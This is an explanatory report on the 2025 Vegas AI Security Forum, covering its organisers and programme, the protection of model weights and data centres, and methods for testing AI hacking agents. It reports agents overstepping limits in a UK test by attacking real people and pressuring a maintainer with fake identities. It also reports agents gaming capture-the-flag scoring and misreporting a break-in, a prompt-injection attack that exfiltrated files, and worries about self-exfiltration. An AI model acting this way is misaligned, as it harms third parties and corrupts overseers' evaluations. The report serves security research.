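# The Vegas AI Security Forum 2025

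## What the forum was, who ran it and what record it left

The Vegas AI Security Forum '25 was a one-day, invitation-only meeting on securing advanced AI systems. It took place on Thursday 7 August 2025 at the Palms Casino Resort in Las Vegas, alongside the hacker convention DEF CON 33. A small group of organisers has run such meetings since 2024 under the name AI Security Forum. They planned for about 200 researchers, engineers and policymakers, and chose attendees from those who applied.

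The forum was about frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time. A trained model consists of numbers called model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's consent or safeguards. Much of the work of securing frontier AI is therefore protecting the files that hold the weights. The rest concerns what models do once they are running, especially as AI agents, which use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out tasks in several steps. An outsider can trick an agent into working against its user, and criminals can use one to attack other people's networks. Some researchers also worry that an agent may come to act against its own developer.

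### The week in Las Vegas

Two large security conferences take place in Las Vegas in early August. Black Hat is the more corporate one, with research talks, paid training and a vendor hall. DEF CON, which began in 1993, is a hacker convention with talks and hacking contests. Black Hat (2025) scheduled its event for 2 to 7 August at the Mandalay Bay Convention Center, with the research talks on the last two days. DEF CON 33 ran from 7 to 10 August at the Las Vegas Convention Center, according to the digital-rights group EFF, which had a booth there. The forum took place on 7 August, the one day the conferences overlapped, so anyone who spent the whole day at the Palms missed Black Hat's final day of talks.

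Meeting in Las Vegas is practical because the right people are already in town. Black Hat (2025) counted 20,000 in-person attendees. *Critical Infrastructure, the CVE Program, K-12 Cyber, and Cyber Civil Defense* (2025), from the think tank IST, lists government officials, vendors, researchers, journalists and students among those who come each year.

AI was also a main subject at both conferences by then. *Hacker, bodyguard, target* (Goldman, 2025), an article in Fortune, described AI there as a target, a defender and an attacker, and gave an example of each. At Black Hat, researchers from the security firm Zenity showed how a document with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT search a victim's files and send out what it found. At DEF CON, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished a two-year contest for AI systems that find and fix software flaws. Keane Lucas of Anthropic described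 how the company had entered its Claude model in seven hacking competitions, where it often placed in the top quarter but fell well behind on the hardest problems. The forum drew on the same material, and Andrew Carney, the manager of DARPA's contest, was on its morning programme.

### The organisers

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund and ERA jointly ran the Las Vegas forum, which Harrison Gietz, Nandini Shiralkar, Caleb Parikh and Eli Parkes organised. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (2023) introduced itself as a grantmaker that deals only with catastrophic risks from AI and pays for technical safety research, policy work and the training of new people. It has since taken a particular interest in building a field where AI and information security meet. ERA runs a fellowship programme, and Gietz took questions about the forum at an ERA address. The AI Security Forum has charitable status through its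 fiscal sponsor, the US nonprofit Hack Club.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry alliance, co-sponsored the dinner. It had marked its first anniversary that July by publishing principles for AI agents. CoSAI advertised the evening to its members as a joint reception and let each sponsor organisation bring up to three guests, so the dinner guests probably differed somewhat from the audience at the talks.

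FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, is sometimes mistakenly credited with the Las Vegas forum. It co-ran the Paris edition six months earlier with the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, answered enquiries about that edition and published its talks. But FAR.AI's *Past Events*, a list that runs to July 2026, includes the Paris edition and not the Las Vegas one. The August 2025 entries in its *All Recordings* are three talks from its own weekly seminar. In November 2026, its *Events* listed no Las Vegas forum, past or upcoming.

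### Earlier and later editions

The series began with the X-infosec Forum in 2023. *Consider attending the AI Security Forum '24, a 1-day pre-DEFCON event* (Rogers-Smith, 2024) gives a rough breakdown of its attendees. AI companies and research organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind accounted for 30 to 40%, universities for 20 to 25%, government agencies and think tanks for 15 to 20%, and other technology firms for about 15%. The remaining 10 to 15% were independent researchers, consultants, nonprofits and funders.

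Rogers-Smith said he and his fellow organisers were motivated by what they saw as a significant chance of transformative AI within ten years. They thought securing such systems was necessary to prevent a global catastrophe, and doubted the work was on track to finish in time. They wanted a shared picture of the state of AI security, more people working on the largest gaps, and new collaborations. A security engineer can support these aims without accepting the ten-year forecast, which may be part of why the meetings have attracted ordinary security vendors as well as people who study catastrophic risk.

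The AI Security Forum planned its 2024 edition for 8 August, with about 180 places at a venue a short drive from DEF CON 32. Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, ran it with the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. The advertised speakers included Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer; Sella Nevo of the think tank RAND; and Dan Lahav, head of the AI security company Pattern Labs. All three were on the Las Vegas programme again in 2025.

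The forum met once a year until 2025, when it held four editions. The Paris edition was on 9 February, in the days around the French government's AI Action Summit. Washington followed on 9 July, at the National Press Club, and Las Vegas in August. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund ran the Tel Aviv edition with Heron, an AI security initiative. It was planned for about 200 people on 10 December, during the city's CyberWeek. Parikh, the closest the series has to permanent staff, was on the organising team of every edition from 2024 on.

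The themes shifted as the series grew. In 2024, and again in Paris, the organisers listed policy on AI's hacking abilities as a core theme, along with "self-exfiltration", the possibility that a model copies its own weights out of its developer's control. Neither phrase was on the 2025 Las Vegas list, which added the security of the AI supply chain, AI as an insider risk (a broader version of the worry about self-exfiltration) and hardware-enabled verification, the use of chips or attached devices to prove facts about what a computer is running. By then, the policy discussion had its own meeting in Washington.

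The AI Security Forum later put attendance at that first Washington meeting at about 150 and announced a second for 18 June 2026, though the announcement alone does not show that the second meeting took place. It is also unclear whether Las Vegas had its own edition in August 2026. FAR.AI's lists do not settle this, because FAR.AI did not run the 2025 Las Vegas forum and would have had no obvious reason to list a successor.

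### The programme

The morning was a single stream in the hotel's Grand Ballroom. Parikh was scheduled to open it, followed by four twenty-minute keynotes. Nevo was to review the past year in frontier AI security. Clinton was to discuss Anthropic's path to ASL-3, or AI Safety Level 3, a set of security and deployment safeguards in the company's safety policy. Joshua Saxe, who leads AI security at Meta, was to discuss agents that make sensitive decisions while reading material an attacker may have planted. Carney was to give the latest news from DARPA's contest.

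After lunch the day split into 19 sessions in four rooms, which the organisers sorted into four tracks:

- **Securing AI infrastructure** had six sessions, among them talks on hardware supply chains, on the building of very large data centres and on the protection of model weights.
- **AI for defensive security** also had six, including one on proving software correct and one on AI tools for protecting AI developers themselves.
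- **Offensive security and evaluations** had five, on AI systems that attack computers and on how to measure what they can do.
- **Hardware-enabled verification** had two, both hour-long workshops.

The track names only loosely describe the sessions in them. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, had two sessions on AI agents that might conspire against the company that built them, both listed under defensive security. The infrastructure track included a discussion of a report on secure AI agents and a tabletop exercise in which participants would play out the decisions of AI companies and governments over the coming decade.

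Ten of the 19 sessions were half-hour talks and three were fireside chats. The other six were hour-long participatory sessions. For two of these, attendees needed a laptop with particular software already installed so that they could build a test for an AI agent or set an agent to a hacking task. Up to four sessions ran at once, so nobody could have attended them all. A 45-minute closing panel for everyone began at half past six, with Shlegeris, Yaron Singer of Cisco, Jack Miller of the start-up HelmGuard AI and Nicole Nichols of Palo Alto Networks. Dinner and an hour-long demo fair in the foyer followed.

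### The speakers

The AI Security Forum listed 26 speakers with their employers.

| Kind of employer | Speakers |
|---|---|
| AI developers | Jason Clinton and Wim van der Schoot (Anthropic), Joshua Saxe (Meta) |
| Established technology and security companies | Nicole Nichols (Palo Alto Networks), Yaron Singer (Cisco), Robert Duhart Jr (Oracle), Chris Thompson (IBM, and his own firm RemoteThreat) |
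| Start-ups and small firms | Will Pearce and Nick Landers (Dreadnode), Dan Lahav (Pattern Labs), Jacob Lagerros (Ulyssean), Brendan Dolan-Gavitt (XBOW), Yogev Bar-On (Attestable), Jack Miller (HelmGuard AI), Jason Gross (Theorem Labs), Alexis Carlier (Asymmetric Security), Camille Stewart Gloster (CAS Strategies) |
| Think tanks, research nonprofits and philanthropy | Sella Nevo and Mauricio Baker (RAND), Buck Shlegeris (Redwood Research), Lauren Mangla (AI Futures), Mark Greaves (Schmidt Sciences) |
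| Government bodies | Andrew Carney (DARPA), Nora Ammann (ARIA), Philippos Giavridis and Vy Hong (UK AISI) |

Small companies are the largest group, with ten of the 26, and several of them sell the kind of protection or testing that their founders spoke about. The companies that train frontier models had three speakers in total. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had none, though either may have had people in the audience. Mikel Rodriguez of Google DeepMind was an advertised speaker in 2024.

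The government speakers came from ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Nobody on the list makes or enforces law. For its Washington forum a month earlier, the AI Security Forum had listed two members of the House of Representatives, Bill Foster and Don Beyer, along with a Senate policy adviser and a fellow attached to the congressional committee on China. The organisation appears to have divided its work between the two meetings, with legislators in Washington and engineers in Las Vegas.

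The forum also drew on a fairly stable group of people. Eight of the nine advisers listed on the AI Security Forum's *About* page were on the Las Vegas speaker list, as were seven of the 19 featured speakers from Paris. The choice of topics is therefore better evidence of what this group considered urgent in summer 2025 than of what the security profession as a whole did.

### Attendance and the public record

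All of this describes what was planned, and the organisers warned that session times might change. Their speaker list and schedule also do not fully match. Six people on the speaker list have no session listed, two sessions have no presenter, and two presenters on the schedule, Twig Theis and Daisy Newbold-Harrop, are missing from the speaker list. Most of these gaps are probably there because the web page was unfinished, but they mean that the schedule is not enough to establish who spoke.

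The figure of about 200 is also a plan, which CoSAI repeated in an invitation sent before the event. In Paris, the AI Security Forum had planned for 150 people, and FAR.AI later reported around 200 in *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* (2025), a third more. Attendance in Las Vegas could have differed from the plan by as much in either direction.

No final count, recording or attendee's account of the Las Vegas event has been found, though the press may have mentioned it in passing. The Paris event is much better documented. FAR.AI published a summary of the main talks within about a month, put full recordings on its YouTube channel and gave sessions their own pages. The transcript of Lahav and Nevo's talk there, *The AI Security Landscape*, which discusses the threat from hostile states, is still available. The difference is probably because FAR.AI, which routinely films and publishes talks,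 had no part in Las Vegas.

The forum's rules may also have limited what was made public. The AI Security Forum's *Information Sharing Policy* (2024) restricted recording to select sessions and let speakers opt out. Some sessions ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it. The organisers expected no journalists, and the whole event was off the record for press purposes. The policy dates from the week of the 2024 forum, and it is unknown whether the same terms applied a year later. For most of the Las Vegas sessions, the public has a title, usually a paragraph of advance description, and whatever the speakers published elsewhere on the same subject.

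## Protecting model weights and the data centres that hold them

Much of the work on protecting model weights goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) published just over a year before the Las Vegas forum. Three of the Las Vegas speakers, Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and Yogev Bar-On, co-wrote it. RAND also thanked four others on the speaker list for expert advice, including Jason Clinton and Wim van der Schoot of Anthropic.

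RAND focused on weights partly because someone who steals them can skip the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, and pay only for the computers to run the model. Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets, such as a model's basic design, which an engineer can remember. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and most people who use them never need to read the whole file.

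### Five levels of attacker and defence

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Some are ordinary, such as guessing a password or bribing an employee, while others, such as a military takeover of the building, are open only to states. It then sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill, and used the experts' input to score how feasible each method was for each category.

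The security levels SL1 to SL5 match those categories. A system at a given level can probably stop attackers in the matching category and all weaker ones, although RAND makes a more cautious claim for SL5. Each defence first appears at the lowest level where attackers have a realistic chance of using the method it guards against.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of added defences |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target indiscriminately | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
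| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, compulsory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on output rate built into hardware, four independent layers |
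| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers |

A speaker in *Security*, a talk that FAR.AI published, said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which would fail even SL2, one of the lower security levels.

A developer at SL3 can still work much like an ordinary technology company. Its staff reach the weights through a restricted software interface, and its security team tries to reduce how many people and programs can access them. SL5 would change how the company operates. The weights would sit on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. Someone would supervise everyone who enters. Hardware and software would come only from the developer or an extremely reliable supplier. Engineers would not be allowed to plug in an outside device to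 diagnose a fault on the isolated network, even a critical one.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first attempt at detailed requirements for data centres at that level.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state. The upper levels are therefore based on informed judgement. RAND had little public evidence to check them against, because most of the advanced operations its interviewees knew of had never been made public.

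### Why plan for attacks by states

In their Paris talk of February 2025, Lahav and Nevo argued that AI companies should prepare for the strongest attackers. Lahav said that anyone who obtains a model can remove many of its safeguards fairly easily, so "you can't be safe if you're not secure". He thought the leading AI companies were badly placed to resist such attackers, partly because many are start-ups whose products have to be online worldwide. People he had interviewed from the intelligence community told him that China directly employs more than 100,000 hackers.

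Nevo added that states may know of methods that nobody else does. Computers give off electromagnetic radiation, which someone with the right equipment can use to work out what a computer is processing. Most people learned of this in 1985, when the researcher Van Eck published the technique, but some governments had used it since the Second World War. Nevo inferred that governments probably have other such methods today. The example supports having several independent layers of defence, since a developer cannot design a specific defence against a method it has never heard of. However, one historical case cannot show how large governments' lead is now.

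Nevo also complained that companies had not acted on RAND's warnings. One warning was about distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers. OpenAI had just accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this. Distillation is a particular problem for the RAND approach because the rival never touches the protected file. Another warning was about the software that runs AI models, and Meta had recently disclosed a flaw in such software that let outsiders run code on servers holding weights.

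Nevo's Las Vegas keynote was to update this picture. The AI Security Forum also announced a conversation between Lahav and Caleb Parikh about founding a company in this field and the realities of working on weight security outside the AI developers.

### Anthropic's ASL-3

Clinton's keynote was to cover the difficulties Anthropic had in reaching ASL-3. The company had described the ASL-3 safeguards three months earlier in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), and activated them in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4.

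Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but the model did clearly better on related tests than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic could no longer rule it out. It applied the safeguards as a precaution and kept the option of withdrawing them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

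The deployment safeguards in ASL-3 mainly filter what users can get from the model. They depend on the weights being secure, since a stolen copy would run without the safeguards.

Anthropic's security standard covers attacks by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, hacktivists and most employees. It also covers state hackers who use broad methods and do not single out Anthropic. It excludes attacks by state programmes that specifically target the company and by about ten other groups with state-like resources.

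ASL-3 also excludes some of Anthropic's own staff from the attackers it is meant to stop. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended its policy to leave out "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. ASL-3 is narrower on this point than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, which makes the exclusion awkward.

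Anthropic still has defences against the people it excluded. An employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. The exclusion means Anthropic does not promise that these measures will stop a determined insider.

Two-party approval was one of more than 100 new controls. Anthropic said 5.2% of its employees worked in security and related jobs, near the bottom of the 5 to 10% it had expected to need. It acknowledged that some controls still had exceptions and could be bypassed. Outside auditors had examined an early design, but the public evidence that the finished system works comes mainly from Anthropic.

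### How limits on outgoing data slow a theft

Anthropic described one of its measures as more experimental than the rest. It limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which turns the size of the file into an advantage for the defender. The calculation is simple:

time to steal the weights = file size ÷ permitted rate

Anthropic's report gives neither the size of its models nor its limits, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the thief can use the full permitted rate.

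| Permitted rate | Time to copy two terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

The fastest rate would let the thief finish before anyone read the first alert, while the slowest would give the security team six months to notice. Anthropic hopes eventually to set limits so low that an attacker would struggle to finish before being detected, even after breaking through most of the company's other defences.

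A thief can shorten these times by storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen. This makes the file a quarter of the size, usually with some loss of quality, and cuts 185 days to 46. If ten outgoing connections each had their own limit, the theft would take a tenth of the time, so the limit has to apply to all of them together. The limit also would not stop someone from carrying out a storage drive.

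The developer cannot set the limit below what its business needs. Suppose a service sends its customers a million tokens, or fragments of words, every second, at four bytes each. That takes 32 megabits per second. A thief who used all of it could copy the weights in under six days, but the customers would notice immediately. Hiding the theft in 1% of the traffic would take about 19 months. Research is harder to accommodate, because engineers sometimes have a legitimate reason to move a whole model from one data centre to another.

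RAND's experts had disagreed about rate limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. RAND put the hardware version at SL4, so Anthropic was trying out an early form of a defence meant for state attackers. Anthropic called its own limits "preliminary" in May 2025.

### What Anthropic promises now

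Anthropic still promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but it has become more cautious about promising anything stricter. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten that February, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could dramatically accelerate AI research, but Anthropic will not commit to doing this alone. It argues that if one careful developer stopped to build stronger defences while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

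In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the independent evaluator METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated R&D. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

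Anthropic sets out its current security goals in a public roadmap, last updated on 19 October 2026. By July 2027 it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements across its systems. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that such targets are public goals and not commitments. Anthropic does report whether it meets them, which gives outsiders something to check. But it redacts details of its current protections to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders cannot tell how far above ASL-3 those protections now are.

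Anthropic's work on isolated networks, the central idea of SL5, has moved faster than the company expected. In May 2026 it doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon. It had not focused on the corresponding physical security.

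### Buildings and hardware

Two Las Vegas sessions dealt with physical security. Jacob Lagerros of Ulyssean planned an interactive demonstration of how an attacker might approach one of the world's largest AI data centres, then under construction. It would use only public information, including satellite footage, amateur drone recordings and utility diagrams. He also planned to simulate how a site might connect tens of thousands of Nvidia chips.

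These sources are useful together. Satellite images can show where the cooling equipment and electrical substations are, and a utility diagram may show which lines feed them. A network simulation can suggest where data would enter and leave. Lagerros wanted to trace attacks that cross between the physical and digital sides, such as one that uses access to a building to reach its network.

Such information is probably more useful for sabotage than for theft. Someone who wants to cut the power may only need to find the right equipment, while a thief still has to get inside and copy the weights. RAND's levels do not measure protection against sabotage, because its report covers only the theft and copying of weights. A developer could in principle score well on them and still have a data centre that is easy to shut down.

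The construction schedule makes these questions urgent. RAND warned that SL4 may require changes to how developers set up data centres, and that some SL5 measures could take years. Guarded rooms, separate networks and special hardware are much cheaper to plan for before a site opens than to add afterwards.

Twig Theis was to discuss attacks on the hardware supply chain. Many companies work on a server or its parts before it reaches a data centre, including chip designers, factories, assemblers and shippers. Anyone who tampers with it along the way has bypassed the owner's defences before the owner turns it on. Theis planned to cover the risks from design to decommissioning, when discarded equipment may still contain sensitive data, and to connect them to export controls, which depend on knowing where chips really are.

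RAND's hardware requirements rise steeply from SL3 to SL5. At SL3, the developer must choose hardware carefully, and at SL4 it must have the code inside each device audited. Few companies could meet the SL5 rule on suppliers, since nearly all buy their AI chips from another company.

Anthropic's 2025 report described buying hardware from a restricted list of vetted vendors and managing how staff laptops are set up. The company added goals for the physical security of data centres only in October 2026, saying these matter more as it builds its own data centres.

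### AI tools and a tabletop exercise

Alexis Carlier of Asymmetric Security planned to argue that AI should help protect model weights. He thought many companies were already selling AI security products, but very few were working on the most important problems facing developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He wanted builders to speed up work on the most important defensive abilities and to rethink security for a world where intelligence is abundant, instead of just automating existing procedures.

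One example of such rethinking is to have AI review a large company's records. A human team can check only a small share of them, but a model could check nearly all. Anthropic has since set a similar goal. By January 2027, it wants to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models.

Some evidence suggests that AI can do parts of this work well. Anthropic compared an automated attacker with people who had tried to get past its biological-weapons filters for a reward. In all 24 comparisons, the AI matched or beat the best human attempt, and it took one or two days instead of weeks or months. But this was a test of filters, and protecting weights also involves people, buildings and hardware. A monitoring system that can read all of a company's records would also be a tempting target for attackers.

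Van der Schoot's tabletop exercise covered the strategic decisions of companies and governments. It assumed that superhuman AI might change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did, though an exercise cannot show how likely that is. It can help a security engineer understand why a government might suddenly care about stolen model weights, and a policy adviser understand why a company cannot secure a data centre in a week.

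### How long secrecy protects a capability

Protecting a model's weights is less useful if anyone can soon download an equally good model. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

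People can run a downloadable model without its developer watching, and can often train away its refusals. If a closed model can help someone make a biological weapon, a downloadable one may be able to do the same within a year, however well the closed model's developer guards its weights. RAND accepts part of this argument, agreeing that there is no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public.

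The short gap also makes slow theft less attractive. In the example above, a thief limited to one megabit per second needs 185 days, and a free model may well have caught up by then. A defender only has to delay the thief until the weights are no longer worth stealing.

The main reply is that Raschka's comparison leaves out the stronger models that developers have but do not sell. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic had two unreleased successors to its Claude Mythos 5 model in August and was using the better one heavily. In November it delayed the release of its latest model by six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company was worried about misuse and unauthorised actions by the model, not about theft. But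 such a delay lengthens the time during which the weights are worth stealing.

A lead of a few months can also matter a great deal. If defenders get a model that is good at finding software flaws six months before criminals do, they can fix many of those flaws first. A lead in AI research could matter even more, because a company can use its best model to build the next one.

It is less clear how much the gap would widen with better security. Competitors can catch up through their own research, which security cannot prevent, or through distillation. They can also learn how a leading company trains its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from July 2026, lists 44 ways to obtain such knowledge and notes that a brief conversation can convey some of it.

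On these figures, protecting weights provides months of delay, and perhaps somewhat more for an unreleased model. That can justify a large effort while a model is new, but it gives little reason to assume that a dangerous ability will stay contained. The case for guarding against sabotage does not depend on the gap, because an attacker who alters a model or shuts down a data centre does the same damage whether or not a rival model is free to download.

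## Testing AI that finds and fixes software flaws

A few months' lead over attackers helps defenders more if their models are good at finding and fixing software flaws. In 2025 it was hard to measure how good they were, and two of the Las Vegas sessions were about why. The usual test was the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, a hacking exercise in which the goal is to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. Researchers like CTF challenges because a computer can mark them by checking whether the agent submitted the right text.

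Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges also differ from real hacking. Daisy Newbold-Harrop planned to argue that they often test one isolated skill and have published solutions, which a model may have read during training. Another session started from the complaints that CTF applications are smaller than real ones and contain hints. An agent can also reach the flag by an unintended route. eSecurity Planet's *BSides 2026* (2026) described research in which models found the flag through exposed passwords or leftovers from the test's set-up, and the scoring still counted a successful attack.

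CTF challenges have since become too easy for the best models. No model could complete UK AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Publicly available models are not far behind. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

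Published solutions cannot explain all of this improvement, because models also improved on challenges that Dan Lahav's company Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) keeps private. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the success rate on the hard challenges was near zero until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn.

### Simulated networks

Newbold-Harrop's answer was to test models on whole networks of simulated computers. She planned to present UK AISI's link between Inspect, its open-source framework for testing AI, and Proxmox, which runs virtual machines. These behave like separate computers, each with its own operating system. A tester can join several into something like a small office network, with servers, user accounts and weaknesses, and test an agent on it.

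UK AISI released the tools for this kind of testing on the day of the forum. As its paper *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains, Inspect stays outside the simulated network and sends in the commands the model asks to run, so the tester controls what the model can reach. The toolkit also supports containers, which are lighter than virtual machines but less isolated. UK AISI recommends Proxmox for high-risk tests.

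Attendees at one of the forum's workshops were to build their own test with a related package. According to UK AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, a tester needs only two configuration files, one for the task and one for the computers it runs on. The package also encourages testers to check that their task can be solved.

The Last Ones, one of UK AISI's simulated networks, belongs to an imaginary company. A full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete takeover, and UK AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps but would have scored zero on a test with a single flag at the end.

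UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second network, which includes industrial equipment, in three of ten.

UK AISI also estimates how long a task a model can handle, measured by the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, though it is unclear by how much because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

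The simulated networks are easier targets than most real ones because the agent starts with access, nobody is defending, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies, and it is adding active defences to later tests. Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* gives some evidence from a real, hardened network, where an agent called ARTEMIS worked for ten hours without supervision and found critical flaws.

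Realistic tests can also endanger people who aren't part of them. In July 2026, UK AISI ran one challenge 122 times with seven models, giving them open internet access and switching off the developers' misuse filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

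In some of the runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable to the agent by permitted means. UK AISI is adding live monitoring and more checks that each task is solvable. The same month, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Real applications with planted flags

The other session proposed testing agents on real web applications from Docker Hub, a public library of software packaged to run with little set-up. The plan was to have an AI agent install the applications, plant flags in them and set a second agent to look for zero-days, flaws unknown to those who could fix them.

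The session had no listed presenter, but Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW, a company that builds hacking agents, probably gave it. He was on the forum's speaker list and presented the same method at Black Hat that day in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (2025).

Dolan-Gavitt explained the need for flags with a medical example. If a test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, then among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are ill will test positive, but so will 9,999 of those who are healthy. Only about 1% of the positive results are correct. Serious flaws are also rare, so even if a model usually judges code correctly, most of the flaws it reports will be false alarms. Letting the model run commands to check its own work did not solve this. One agent presented a password file as proof of a break-in, but it had read the file on its own machine.

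A planted flag is a long random string put where only a successful break-in can reach it, such as in a protected file or a database. The agent cannot guess the string, so if it produces the string, it has broken in. Ordinary code can check the string without AI, so the agent can try any number of times without making more work for people. XBOW attacked each application 100 times for each kind of flaw.

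The method has limits. Some applications, such as those on home storage servers, deliberately let users read any file, so capturing a flag there does not prove a flaw. XBOW also had to change default passwords first, because otherwise agents completed the task by logging in as the administrator instead of finding a flaw. Some flaws do not expose a secret and need different checks. Agents found three ways to pass one of those checks without finding a real flaw.

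Flags may also make agents look more capable than they are, because a criminal looking for something worth stealing has no flag to find. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* found that a clear goal keeps an agent working after partial progress. Without one, agents tended to report false alarms and exaggerate minor findings.

By August 2025, XBOW had reported 174 flaws in software from Docker Hub and had about 650 more waiting. Dolan-Gavitt found that the hardest part to automate was tracking down the maintainers and sending them reports. The maintainers of one program had not replied after 90 days.

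These numbers show that an agent can find real flaws, but not how many it misses, because nobody knows how many flaws a real application has.

### Dreadnode's evaluations

Will Pearce and Nick Landers of Dreadnode, a company that builds and tests hacking agents, each had a session. Pearce planned to present the company's findings on taking software apart, attacking networks in several steps and hunting for bug bounties, which companies pay for reported flaws. He expected the technology to help "all sides". Landers was to teach attendees to build agents with Dreadnode's open-source tools.

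Two months earlier, *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) had tested twelve models on 70 CTF challenges in which the target was an AI system. Most models had ten tries at each challenge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, solving 43 challenges (61%) at least once, but it succeeded in only 47% of its tries. On hard challenges it succeeded in 14% of its tries, and half of the models never solved one. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are mainly a record of what models could do that summer.

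Dawson and colleagues also reported that models were over 5,000 times faster than people on hard challenges. This is probably an exaggeration. People took an average of 42 hours on one simple challenge, which 82% of them solved, so the recorded times probably included sleep and other activities.

Reaching the flag is only part of a professional's job, because a company that pays someone to attack its network also wants them to stay within agreed limits and not crash the servers. In *PentestJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2025) had an agent attack a practice network of five machines, then had other models grade its methods. Experts had broken the job into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent avoided a forbidden machine and whether it tried several approaches before giving up.

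The F1 score measured how closely the models' grades matched those of human experts, penalising both wrongly passing the agent and wrongly failing it. The best model scored 0.83 out of 1. Cheaper, weaker models could grade the work of stronger ones, which matters because an attack took 138 tool calls on average, and few companies could pay experts to read many records of that length.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

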